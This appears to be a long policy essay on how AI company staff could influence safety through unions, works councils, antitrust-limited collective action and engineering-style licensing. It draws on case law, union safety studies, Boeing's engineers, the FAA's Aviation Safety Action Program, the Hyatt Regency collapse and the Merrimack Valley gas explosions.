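The Act's right for unions to enter workplaces took effect on 30 October. An employer has 15 working days to answer a request, and then the two sides have 25 working days to negotiate. If they can't agree, either side can ask the Central Arbitration Committee to decide, but must ask within 55 working days of the original request, according to CMS's *Trade union access rights*.

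Prospect, a union for engineers, scientists and other professionals, announced its agreement with Google on 2 November. The agreement lets Prospect talk to Google's British staff in person and online, and hold sessions about joining a union at offices including King's Cross in London. Stan reports that Google has more than 7,000 staff in Britain. Prospect had signed a similar deal with Meta in September, covering about 5,000 staff. Google said it made the agreement to comply with the new law (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

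Access gives a union much less than recognition does. Prospect hopes to recruit enough members to seek recognition and so gain a say over pay, flexible working and how Google rolls out AI. It can't organise a strike through the statutory right of access, as Wedlake Bell's *The new right of access for trade union* explains. The penalties for breaking an access agreement are also small for Google, whose parent company takes in more than £500,000 every minute. The maximum is £75,000 for a first penalty, £150,000 for a second and £500,000 after that, according to Shoosmiths' *How will the trade union right of access impact employers*.

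Unions at the same company can block one another, because British law generally bars a claim for compulsory recognition covering workers whom another independent union already represents. In a case that reached the Court of Appeal in 2005, a newspaper group had recognised a small union with at most one member among the group's sports journalists, which defeated a claim by the much larger National Union of Journalists. Nothing suggests that Google plans to do the same, but unions that want a say over safety have good reason to agree early which workers each will represent.

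### Ways round a narrow scope

The simplest solution is for the employer to agree to discuss more than the law requires. In 2023, Microsoft's game studio ZeniMax agreed with its American union to give notice when its use of AI might affect members' work, and to bargain over it if asked. The agreement protects staff rather than the public, but it shows that a technology company will sometimes accept terms about AI in a union contract.

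A union can make concessions on issues the employer must discuss, such as pay, in return for action on issues it need not discuss, such as outside safety reviews. Suppose 1,200 staff earn £150,000 on average and accept a pay rise one percentage point lower than they could have won. The company saves £1.8 million a year, enough to pay 12 outside safety reviewers at the same salary. It is unclear whether many members would vote for this.

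Staff can also link public safety to their own working conditions. American nurses do this when they bargain over how many patients each nurse looks after, since overwork harms both nurses and patients. Testers at an AI company could demand at least ten working days for each safety test, and protection from discipline if they refuse to sign a report they believe is false. Both demands concern how people work, so they are much more likely to count as compulsory bargaining subjects in the United States or as grounds for a trade dispute in Britain. But the company could still release the model after reading the report.

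British law also gives individuals a protection that few American workers have. An employer can't dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect "other persons" from a danger the employee reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v. City Restaurants* (1999), a chef left his job after refusing to cook chicken he thought was unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" included the customers. An engineer who refused to launch a model that was helping someone make a weapon could make the same argument. But it would be difficult to prove that a danger was imminent if it might take years to appear.

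Staff can also organise through works councils, elected bodies that represent all staff and not just union members. In Britain, 2% of a company's employees, and at least 15 people, can ask it to set up formal arrangements for informing and consulting staff. At Google that would take about 140 people, far fewer than a union needs. If the two sides can't agree on the details, the default rules require the company to tell representatives how its activities are likely to develop. But the company can withhold information that would seriously harm the business, and it only has to listen to the representatives' views.

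Board seats avoid the problem of scope because directors can discuss anything the company does. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 staff in Germany, though shareholders can win a tied vote. Britain and the United States don't require this, but a union can ask for a seat. The head of the United Auto Workers joined Chrysler's board in 1980 after the union accepted cuts to help save the company. A staff director at an AI company would see the plans for new models, but would normally owe a duty to the company and might have to withhold information from colleagues.

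### Why antitrust law treats professions differently from unions

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A union is in one sense such an agreement, because workers who could compete for jobs agree not to undercut each other. Congress therefore exempted unions, first in the Clayton Act of 1914 and then more effectively in 1932. Professionals who sell their services as independent businesses are not exempt. AI staff are employees, so a professional body that bargained for them might qualify as a union, but one that set rules for a whole market would find it much harder to qualify.

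In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because antitrust law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". A society of AI engineers that told companies to stop racing would have the same difficulty, because its whole argument would be that competition makes AI dangerous.

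In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees, which almost everyone thought too low. The city gave in within about two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott even if higher fees led to better defence for their clients. If the lawyers had been the city's employees, they could have relied on the exemption for unions.

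State licensing boards have some protection from antitrust law, which generally doesn't apply to what a state does. But in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. Practising dentists held six of the North Carolina board's eight seats, and the board had sent dozens of letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. To keep its immunity, a state AI board run by engineers from the leading companies would need a state official with the power to overrule it. Chinmayi Sharma's single federal board would largely avoid this problem if Congress authorised its restrictions.

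Professional bodies can still write safety standards, as long as their procedures are fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with people they had recruited to join, who voted down a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The Supreme Court upheld the plastic-pipe maker's right to sue. An AI company could try to pack a professional body's meeting in the same way to block a standard that favoured a competitor.

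European courts are more willing to consider a profession's reasons for its rules. In *Wouters* (2002), the European Court of Justice accepted that the Dutch bar could stop lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants if this was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law. An AI profession might find it easier to defend a safety rule in Europe than in the United States.

### An agreed refusal to train a model

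Suppose researchers at three rival American companies agree not to train a more powerful model until outsiders have tested the last one. If unions organise the refusal, their antitrust exemption should hold as long as they act in their members' own interests, don't conspire with the companies, and are involved in what legally counts as a labour dispute. Courts have read "labour dispute" fairly broadly. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to load ships trading with the Soviet Union because it had invaded Afghanistan. The Supreme Court held in *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals* (1982) that the refusal could be a labour dispute despite its political motive.

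But the dockworkers lost another case over the same protest. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982), the Court held that they had illegally harmed neutral companies in a dispute with someone else. AI staff would do better to object to how their own employer tests its models than to refuse work for a particular customer. Even then, an exemption from antitrust law would not protect their jobs. A refusal to train a model might be exempt from the Sherman Act, but each company could still dismiss staff for it if it was a protest about the product.

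A professional body that told its members at all three companies to refuse, and threatened to expel anyone who didn't, would be at much greater legal risk. The engineers' society and the Washington lawyers lost on similar facts. A staff association that collected voluntary pledges would have a better defence, because it could argue that its members weren't seeking money. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi because the boycotters were demanding civil rights, not higher incomes. An opponent would reply that AI staff own shares, which could gain value if their companies competed less.

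The legal risk grows if executives join in. Their support has been the best predictor of whether a staff campaign succeeds, but it can also turn an agreement among employees into one among companies. Rivals that agreed to train fewer models would be restricting what they sell, and *Professional Engineers* suggests that a court wouldn't accept safety as a justification.

Four AI subscribers made this argument in a lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object that on 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers say a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent paying customers across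 the country. They don't mind if a company slows down on its own, but they say rivals can't "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

The subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement. Executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law to allow certain safety talks, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting work on safety. At a Senate hearing, Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. No ruling on the subscribers' claims had emerged by early December.

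The lawsuit matters to staff because it also cites "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement signed by employees of rival companies, as evidence that coordination began months earlier. The signatories have a strong defence because they were asking the government to act, and American antitrust law has long allowed competitors to lobby together, even for laws that reduce competition. The subscribers say they don't object to this lobbying. But if the case goes ahead, the subscribers' lawyers could ask to see the emails in which staff at different companies organised the statement, which might make people more reluctant to sign the next one.

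The table applies these rules to five things AI staff might do. "Doubtful" means the courts haven't settled the question or the company might be free to dismiss those who take part. "Barred" means a court would probably order the organisers to stop or to pay damages.

| Action | Union | Professional body | Staff association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby for a law that slows AI development | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
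| Publish a safety standard that companies may ignore | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Strike at one company for more time to test models | Lawful, after a ballot in the UK | Doubtful unless it acts as a union | Lawful in the US, doubtful in the UK |
| Strike at one company to stop it training a model | Doubtful in the US, barred in the UK | Doubtful in the US, barred in the UK | Doubtful in the US, barred in the UK |
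| Organise a refusal at several rival companies to train a model | Doubtful in the US, barred in the UK | Barred | Doubtful in the US, barred in the UK |

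## Whether unions have made the public safer

The law gives unions little say over what an employer makes, but a few unions of scientists and engineers have negotiated terms that bear on public safety. Economists have measured what happened to patients, drivers and people in police custody when workers whose jobs affected their safety unionised or went on strike. None of this evidence comes from AI companies, and the results differ sharply between occupations.

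### Scientists who bargained for the right to speak

Canada's federal scientists study matters such as fish stocks, pollution and the safety of medicines. Under the Conservative government that lost power in 2015, many of them needed permission to talk to reporters. Their union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), surveyed them in 2013, and 90% of those who replied said they couldn't speak freely to the media about their work.

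PIPSC decided to seek protection through its members' contracts. Its president, Debi Daviau, said this seemed to be "the only way to get this government's attention", according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Union to take muzzled science issue to bargaining table with feds*. In Canadian Labour Reporter's *PIPSC's unconventional proposal includes protection from political interference*, one supporter of the goal wondered what the scientists would have to give up in return.

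The union got its clause after the government changed. Federal scientists would be able to discuss their research with the media without first becoming official spokespeople, according to battlefordsNOW's *Union representing public servants reaches tentative agreement*. Research Money reported that departments also promised to write scientific-integrity policies. But the new Liberal government had already told scientists in November 2015 that they could speak. The contract therefore mainly made it harder for a later government to take that freedom away.

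The two promises differ in who hears a complaint. A scientist whose manager forbids an interview can file a grievance and, with the union's backing, take it to an independent labour board. But if the manager leaves the scientist's warning out of a briefing for the minister, the department investigates the complaint itself under its own integrity policy.

The gains were real but partial. When PIPSC repeated its survey in 2017, 53% still said they couldn't speak freely to the media. PIPSC's *A science roadmap for Canada's future*, which draws on 12 years of surveys, reports that early gains in scientific integrity have stalled or reversed and that confidence in evidence-based government policy has fallen from 57% to 44%. These are a union's surveys of its own members, and nobody has measured whether the clause led to safer food or cleaner water.

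Staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) won stronger protection for their scientific integrity in 2024. Government Executive's *EPA union ratifies contract to protect employees’ scientific integrity* (2024) reports that the first Trump administration had imposed a contract on them in 2019. Their union, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), wanted protection in case Trump returned. Its new four-year contract covered about 8,000 people and took effect in June 2024.

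The EPA union's contract let staff report interference with their science without reprisal, for example if a political appointee told a toxicologist to delete a finding that a pesticide harms children. If the union and the agency couldn't settle the dispute, it would go to an independent arbitrator rather than another political appointee, according to HuffPost's *Preparing For A Trump Return, EPA Workers Secure 'Scientific Integrity' Protections*. PEER's *EPA Union Wins Stronger Scientific Integrity Safeguards* (2024) explains that interference could also count as an unfair labour practice, which would give the union a second way to challenge it. Staff could also talk to the press about their work, but Lee (2024) notes that they couldn't share non-public information or imply that the EPA endorsed their opinions.

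The contract lasted about 14 months. In March 2025 President Trump ordered many federal agencies, including the EPA, to stop recognising unions, on the grounds that their work concerned national security. In July the EPA put about 140 employees on leave for signing a public letter that criticised its leadership, and in August it ended the AFGE contract. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workers Denied Arbitration as Trump Takes Aim at Unions* reported that federal staff, including those at the EPA, were losing access to arbitrators as agencies ended union contracts. No arbitrator appears to have ruled on the science clause before the AFGE contract ended.

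The clause failed at the fifth function of a safety institution, which is to hold out under pressure from the state. It failed against the president the union had in mind when it negotiated. AI staff at private companies would be better protected in one respect, because a president has no comparable power to cancel their union contracts. But government AI inspectors could lose their protection in the same way as the EPA's staff, which is a reason not to rely on inspectors alone to keep AI safe.

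### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The closest parallel to a union of AI staff may be the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), which represents engineers at Boeing. They are skilled professionals at a private company, and the public depends on what they build.

In February 2000 more than 15,000 of Boeing's engineers and technical staff walked out for 40 days. The strike slowed aircraft deliveries and won better terms, so it is good evidence that professional engineers will strike and can win. But they struck over pay and benefits, not aircraft safety.

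Their role in safety comes instead from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft and so delegates some of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing gained more of this authority after a 2009 rule change, according to AirInsight's *Another Issue for MAX?* (2019). ArcaMax's *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says* reports that more than 1,000 Boeing engineers now do this checking for the FAA and that the law requires them to put safety first. Boeing still pays them and rates their performance.

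Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Some of the plane's engineers later alleged that managers had pressured them during its development. In 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million over similar behaviour. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure on Safety* (2020) reported that the FAA accused managers of harassing staff to make them inspect an aircraft faster, threatening to replace them, and denying a promotion interview to a manager who had reported the pressure. The next year, 35% of the Boeing employees the FAA interviewed for a survey raised concerns about conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, Aviacionaldia (2021) reported.

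SPEEA represented Boeing's engineers throughout the development of the 737 MAX and did not prevent the disaster. A union can act only on dangers its members know about, and few engineers understood how the plane's new flight-control software could fail. But many knew about the pressure at Boeing, and the union did not stop it.

A later case helps explain why. In 2022 two engineers with delegated authority insisted that Boeing redo some engineering work on its 777 and 787 jets. Both then received poor performance reviews. SPEEA (2024) says their manager admitted marking them down at the request of the managers who had to redo the work. Boeing still refused to change the reviews. One engineer left, and the other filed an internal complaint, which Boeing had to report to the FAA. The Columbian's *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says* reports that Boeing's investigation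 found the reviews did not amount to interference, and that the union went to the National Labor Relations Board to demand a copy of the investigation. Boeing said it had "zero tolerance for retaliation".

The union gave these engineers advice, publicity and a lawyer's letter, but it couldn't correct a performance review. It did have some influence afterwards. One of its officials sat on an expert panel that spent 14 months reviewing Boeing's safety procedures, and the panel reported in February 2024 that the company's system still left room for retaliation through pay. SPEEA also asked Boeing for a programme, of a kind airlines had used for years, in which the company, the union and the FAA would handle safety reports together. By April 2024 the union had complained in a memo that Boeing's counterproposal would "severely restrict the program".

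### How the Aviation Safety Action Program works

The programme SPEEA wanted began as a trial for the pilots of one airline. Unlike the confidential NASA system, it shows a pilot's report to the employer and the regulator, so pilots need a strong assurance that neither will use it against them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the procedure for reporting events such as a descent below the altitude assigned by air traffic control.

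1. The pilot reports the error. The programme's manager logs the report and can remove the pilot's name before passing it on.
2. A committee reviews it. The committee has one member from the airline's management, one from the union and one FAA inspector.
3. The committee decides whether the report qualifies. It rejects reports of reckless or deliberate violations, and reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification.
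4. If it accepts the report, the committee agrees on a remedy, such as retraining. The remedy stays out of the pilot's personnel file.
5. The FAA takes no action against the pilot, provided that the pilot completes the retraining. The airline can't use the report to discipline the pilot, although it may act on evidence that it found independently.
6. If the error points to a wider fault, such as a confusing checklist, the committee recommends a change. The airline may refuse, but the programme's database has to record the reason.

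The committee works by consensus, which means each member must find the decision acceptable, even if it isn't their first choice. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report.

The union's seat matters because a pilot has little reason to trust a promise from an employer and a regulator who could both end the pilot's career. A union representative reads every report that reaches the committee and would notice if the airline began punishing people who filed them. The union can also withdraw from the programme at any time, which would deprive the airline and the FAA of information they couldn't easily get elsewhere. By late 2008 the pilots' programmes at several airlines, including American and Delta, had lapsed after disputes between unions and managers, largely over discipline. The threat to withdraw is therefore credible,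 but carrying it out leaves passengers worse off until the two sides resolve their dispute.

The FAA's seat limits what the union can do for its members. A union might want to protect a pilot who flew drunk, but the rules exclude the report, and the FAA inspector can pass it on for investigation.

Nobody has cleanly measured how many accidents the programme has prevented. American airlines became much safer over the same period, but they also improved training and installed better warning systems.

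### Coal miners and nurses

Coal mining offers some of the best evidence that unions can reduce deaths. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared union and non-union mines among 2,635 underground American coal mines from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for differences such as mine size, age and productivity. Its main estimates imply that a union reduced traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, by 14 to 32%, and deaths by 29 to 83%. The range for deaths is wide because deaths were rare, with 75 at union mines and 278 at the others.

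The union's safety committees carried out their own inspections and accompanied government inspectors on theirs. In extreme cases, the union's contract let them shut a dangerous section of the mine. Few unions of professionals have a comparable power.

These results don't prove that the unions caused the difference. Too few mines gained or lost a union for Morantz to make a reliable before-and-after comparison, and she lacked data on the age and experience of each mine's workers. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no benefit, and her own data show little effect on traumatic injuries before about 1999. This may be because the union needed years to learn how to use the safety laws it had helped pass.

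Union mines also reported about 35% more injuries of less clear-cut kinds, such as strains. Morantz thinks miners at non-union mines may have been afraid to report them. If a union had the same effect at an AI company, staff would report more faults, and anyone who only counted reports would conclude that the company had become more dangerous.

Miners were protecting themselves, but studying nurses' unions can show whether other people benefit. In *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes*, Dube, Kaplan and Thompson (2016) studied Californian hospitals between 1996 and 2005. They matched patient records to 50 union elections, 39 of which the union won. They compared how patients' health changed at hospitals where the union won and at the 11 where it lost, using 13 measures that depend on nursing, such as pressure ulcers, infections and deaths.

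Hospitals where the union won did better on 12 of the 13 measures than those where it lost. If unions made no difference and each measure were an independent coin toss, they would do better on at least 12 about once in 600 tries. The measures come from the same hospitals and probably move together, so the result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. But the largest improvement came in the year of the election, which supports the unions' case. Dube and colleagues also found that quality had been falling at hospitals where nurses tried to unionise, so a simple comparison of hospitals with and without unions would have understated the benefit. The main weakness is that only 11 hospitals voted no.

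An earlier Californian study, Ash and Seago's *Do Unionized Registered Nurses Reduce AMI Mortality?*, also found a benefit. Deaths from heart attacks were 5.5% lower at hospitals with unionised nurses, although the study compared different hospitals, not the same ones before and after unionising. There is still little research. *Nursing unions* (Dierkes, Gigli and colleagues, 2024) searched for studies of what nurses' unions achieve and found 24 articles from nearly 50 years, most of them about outcomes for the nurses.

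The evidence from nursing homes is less encouraging. Aaron Sojourner and colleagues compared American homes where a union narrowly won its election with homes where it narrowly lost, and found no effect on the quality of care. Their method is stronger than that of Dube and colleagues, because the outcome of such close elections is almost random. But Adam Dean and colleagues found in 2022 that during the pandemic, Covid death rates among residents were about 11% lower in American nursing homes with unions, and infection rates among staff were about 7% lower. Staff and residents could infect each other, so a union that obtained masks for its members also protected residents.

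### What strikes and disputes cost the public

Strikes give unions power over employers, but they can also hurt the public. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) examines 50 nurses' strikes in New York State over two decades, comparing patients at hospitals with strikes to patients at nearby hospitals before, during and after each strike. Patients admitted during a strike were 18.3% more likely to die in the hospital and 5.7% more likely to be readmitted within 30 days. This meant about 140 extra deaths among some 38,000 patients.

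American law requires unions to give hospitals ten days' notice of a strike, so the hospitals had time to prepare. But in the working paper that preceded the published study, Gruber and Kleiner found that patients did no better at hospitals that hired replacement nurses. The harm during strikes doesn't contradict the Californian research, because unionized hospitals spend very little of their time on strike. If both findings hold, nurses' unions help patients in most years but endanger them during the few days of a strike.

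A strike by researchers at an AI company would not cause current users this kind of harm, but a strike by the staff who monitor a deployed model for misuse might.

A bitter dispute can do harm even after the strikers come back. In 1994 the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone demanded 12-hour shifts and a 30% pay cut for new employees at several American plants. Workers struck that July, and the company hired permanent replacements. The strikers offered to return the following May, but the union and the company did not agree on a new contract until December 1996. In 2000 Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres because the tread could peel off at speed.

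In *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, Krueger and Mas (2002) examined whether the dispute had contributed to the tyre failures by comparing tyres from the plant in Decatur, Illinois, with tyres of the same size from two plants that had not had such a bitter dispute. Tyres made at Decatur during the dispute were 9% of the total but accounted for about half of the failures. After adjusting for tyre age and other factors, they found that the dispute had raised Decatur's rate of damage and injury claims to more than four times the expected rate. They estimated that the extra defects killed more than 40 people.

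The timing of the complaints doesn't fit the obvious explanation that inexperienced replacements made bad tyres. Complaints were fairly low for tyres made while replacements filled much of the plant. They peaked for tyres made in early 1994, when the company demanded concessions, and again around the start of 1996, when replacements and returning strikers were working side by side. Krueger and Mas suspect that hostility between the groups, or the strain of the dispute, made people careless. They warn against generalising from one company, but Mas later found that construction equipment from factories with contract disputes resold for about 5% less than similar equipment, which suggests that Decatur was not an isolated case.

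Every Firestone tyre in one set of laboratory tests met the standard for its speed rating, even though the Decatur tyres wore out sooner. An AI model built by a resentful team could likewise pass its safety tests and still be worse than it should be. An AI company that broke a strike by replacing half a team, and then put the remaining strikers back to work beside the replacements, would repeat the conditions that preceded Decatur's worst tyres. The union would share the blame if it had started the dispute carelessly.

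### Police officers accused of violence

Unions look worst when the danger to the public comes from their own members. Florida's police officers could already bargain collectively when the state's Supreme Court gave sheriffs' deputies, who do similar work, the same right in 2003. *Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct* (Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport, 2022) uses police departments as a comparison group, drawing on misconduct cases that a state agency recorded between 1996 and 2015. After the ruling, violent incidents at sheriffs' offices rose by about 40% relative to police departments, according to ProMarket.

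The most likely reason is that deputies had less to fear from discipline. Police contracts often give an accused officer extra procedural rights, including the right to appeal a dismissal. According to a review in Jotwell, the legal scholar Stephen Rushin found that cities usually negotiate these protections out of public view. But in a summary for the Cato Institute, Dharmapala and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the increase came from the contracts and how much from the possibility of a union.

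Later research is mixed. Jamein Cunningham, Donn Feir and Rob Gillezeau studied the spread of police bargaining rights across the United States and concluded that these rights could explain about 10% of police killings of non-white civilians between 1959 and 1988. Felipe Goncalves compared Florida agencies where officers voted for a union with agencies where they voted against one, and found no clear increase in misconduct. Bargaining rights may change how managers behave even where no union wins an election, which would help explain why the two Florida results differ. The 40% figure is therefore plausible, but it would be unsafe to assume that every police union has the same effect.

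Pilots' unions also defend members who have made dangerous mistakes, but they have negotiated different terms from police unions. A pilot is protected in return for telling the regulator what went wrong, and only if the violation was not reckless or deliberate. A police officer can be protected without disclosing anything, under a contract that the victims had no part in negotiating.

### Which of these workers AI staff resemble

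Unions have most clearly helped other people where workers faced the same danger, as in nursing homes during the pandemic. When a regulator takes part, a union's protection of its members can also produce information that the public needs. Hospital nurses don't fit neatly into either case, since they rarely share their patients' illnesses. Their unions probably help patients because overworking nurses harms both nurses and patients.

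A union of AI staff has a weaker motive than the miners had to make safety its main business. A miner who ignores a gas leak may die that afternoon. An AI catastrophe could also kill the people who built the system, but each of them would bear only about one eight-billionth of the harm if it were global. AI researchers also often own shares that would gain value if the work went ahead. When their employer's models help to select targets abroad, AI staff face hardly any of the danger.

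Testers are more like nurses. A union that won them more time for each safety test would benefit the public, even if its members only wanted their evenings free.

The police parallel is weaker for now, because AI companies seldom discipline anyone for harming the public. It would strengthen if the law made individual engineers responsible for a model, as supporters of licensing want. A just-cause clause protects both the engineer who reports a skipped test and the one who skipped it. An American union has a legal duty to represent both fairly, and the engineer facing dismissal will usually need the union's help more.

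AI staff have most in common with Boeing's engineers. Both groups check products that their managers are in a hurry to sell. Boeing's engineers had a union, a record of winning strikes and a legal duty to put safety first, but they had no way to bypass the managers who controlled their careers. A union at an AI company would face the same problem unless its contract brought in someone from outside the company.

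An AI version of the pilots' programme could provide that route. Suppose that two weeks after a launch, an engineer realises they ran the main safety test on the wrong version of the model. Admitting this could cost them their job, so they may keep quiet. Under the programme, they would report the mistake to a committee made up of the company, the union and an outsider. The company would have to rerun the test or record why it refused, and the engineer would keep their job. Staff would also know which outsiders they could safely talk to, which has been less clear since OpenAI dismissed three researchers over their dealings with an outside evaluator.

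An AI committee of this kind would struggle to find a suitable outside member. The FAA can ground an aircraft or suspend a pilot's licence, so airlines and pilots benefit when it promises not to. No American agency has similar powers over AI. The European Union's AI Office can fine companies that break the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and it could offer leniency to those that disclose a fault through such a committee. An independent evaluator could serve in the meantime, but it would have no penalty to waive, and the company could withdraw its access if annoyed.

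The union could copy one part of the programme without waiting for a regulator. Its contract could state that deliberately falsifying or hiding a safety result is just cause for dismissal. The union could then save the job of the engineer who tested the wrong model, but would have little chance of saving the job of one who deleted a failed test.

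## What engineering licences have achieved

In the United States, construction of a public bridge can't lawfully begin until a licensed engineer has approved the drawings. This gives the bridge's designer more power than a Boeing engineer who thinks an aircraft is unsafe and has to persuade a manager. American states began licensing engineers in 1907, so there is a long record of where this requirement works and where companies avoid it.

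### Degree, examinations and seal

Each state licenses its own engineers, but the requirements are much the same everywhere. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport and pipeline accidents, lists them in *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019):

1. Earn a four-year degree from an accredited engineering programme.
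2. Pass an examination on the fundamentals of engineering.
3. Work for four years under a licensed engineer.
4. Pass a second examination on professional practice.

The examinations keep many people out. In the year to September 2025, 61% of first-time candidates in civil engineering passed the fundamentals paper, according to *Squared* (2026), a statistical review by NCEES, the council of state licensing boards. Some states license structural engineers separately, and only 13% of first-time candidates passed one of that licence's papers on building design. A low pass rate may reflect high standards, but it could also restrict entry and raise pay, as Friedman argued about doctors and *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* suggests for engineers.

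Someone who completes all four steps becomes a professional engineer and gets a personal seal to stamp on drawings. They may seal only work they had "responsible charge" of, meaning they made the engineering decisions or supervised the people who did. City building departments generally refuse a permit for a large building if the drawings have no seal.

Professional engineers must put public safety first and work only in areas they understand. Under NCEES's model rules for the states, engineers whose judgement is overruled must tell their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if this endangers the public. Engineers who keep quiet can lose their licence. A similar duty to report would be a big change for AI staff, who have struggled to get even a right to speak.

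State governors appoint most members of the boards that hear complaints. Members of the public hold 97 of the 623 seats, fewer than one in six, and engineers, surveyors and other licensed professionals hold most of the rest.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The Kansas City collapse that Chinmayi Sharma cites happened on 17 July 1981, when two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel fell into the crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The licensing case that followed shows what engineers commit to when they use their seal.

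The original drawings hung both walkways, one above the other, from the same six steel rods. The steelwork company found this awkward and proposed two sets of rods, one to hold the upper walkway and the other to hang the lower walkway from it. If two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands now have to hold two people.

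The walkways together weighed 142,000 pounds. If they weighed about the same and the rods shared the load evenly, the load on each connection on the upper walkway rose from about 12,000 pounds to about 24,000, not counting the weight of people. Even the original connections didn't meet the city's building code.

Judge Smith (1988), in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, describes several missed chances to catch the mistake. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, approved the new rods without doing the necessary calculations. He had meant the steel company to design the connections, while the steel company thought the engineers had already done so. When a technician asked him about the change, he replied that it was "basically the same". His boss, Jack Gillum, had sealed the structural drawings without reviewing them or making sure that anyone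 else had. Then part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction, and the owner paid the firm to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look at every connection himself. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in February 1984. A separate state commission heard 27 days of evidence and, in a 442-page decision, found Duncan guilty of gross negligence and misconduct. It held Gillum responsible for Duncan's work because he had sealed it, and also found him grossly negligent. The board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the appeal court upheld the revocations in 1988.

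According to STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, the engineers could not shift the blame to the steel company because the court treated checking the design as a duty they could not delegate. A team that trains an AI model can have a similar gap in checking, for example if the builders assume the testers will look for a fault while the testers assume the builders have ruled it out.

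But licensing did not prevent the deaths in the lobby. A licensed engineer had sealed the drawings, and his licensing board acted only after the collapse. The technician who asked the right question had no safe way to take it beyond Duncan.

### The industrial exemption

Most American engineers never need a licence. State laws often exempt people who work for a manufacturer on its own products, on the theory that the company is responsible for what it sells. New York's exemption (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the public service law and the education law*, 2021) covers a manufacturer's employees when their engineering relates to goods the company makes or sells. A company can therefore sell a car or an airliner without a professional engineer's seal on its design.

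Licensed engineers are hard to count exactly because many hold licences in several states. PDH-Pro's *How Many Engineers are Licensed in the United States* cites an NCEES count of 494,542 licences held in engineers' home states in 2022, which counts each engineer only once. American employers had roughly 1.7 million engineers that year, according to official statistics, so no more than about 30% were licensed. The true share is probably lower, since some licence holders have retired or become managers, and engineers themselves often put it at one in five.

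The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which lost the 1978 antitrust case over competitive bidding, has campaigned against these exemptions for decades. NSPE counts 53 states and territories that allow them in some form. It has an interest in more work for its members, but it concedes that licensing every engineer would not prevent every accident.

If legislators copied engineering law for AI, they could easily copy this exemption too. An AI company makes and sells a product, so nearly all its staff could work without a licence. Sharma's scheme would avoid this by licensing the people whom engineering law usually exempts.

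### The gas explosions in Merrimack Valley

Many states also exempt public utilities. In September 2018, a crew in Lawrence, Massachusetts, was replacing an old cast-iron gas main for Columbia Gas. Pressure regulators controlled the flow of gas based on the pressure in the old main, measured through small pipes called sensing lines. When the crew disconnected the main, its pressure dropped and the regulators opened fully, sending high-pressure gas into pipes that served thousands of homes. The fires and explosions killed an 18-year-old, sent 22 people to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

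The crew had followed its instructions, which left out the step of moving the sensing lines to the new main. The engineer who signed the plans did not have enough experience to take the second licensing examination. The company didn't need a professional engineer's seal because Massachusetts exempted utilities.

The NTSB concluded that a review by every relevant department, together with a professional engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. This conclusion is less certain because two licensed engineers at the company had reviewed and signed off on the project without preventing the mistake. But neither was in responsible charge, and the department that maintained the regulators took no part in the reviews. A professional engineer who had to answer for the whole plan would have had more reason to consult that department. The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on weak engineering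 management and did not include the missing seal in its statement of the probable cause.

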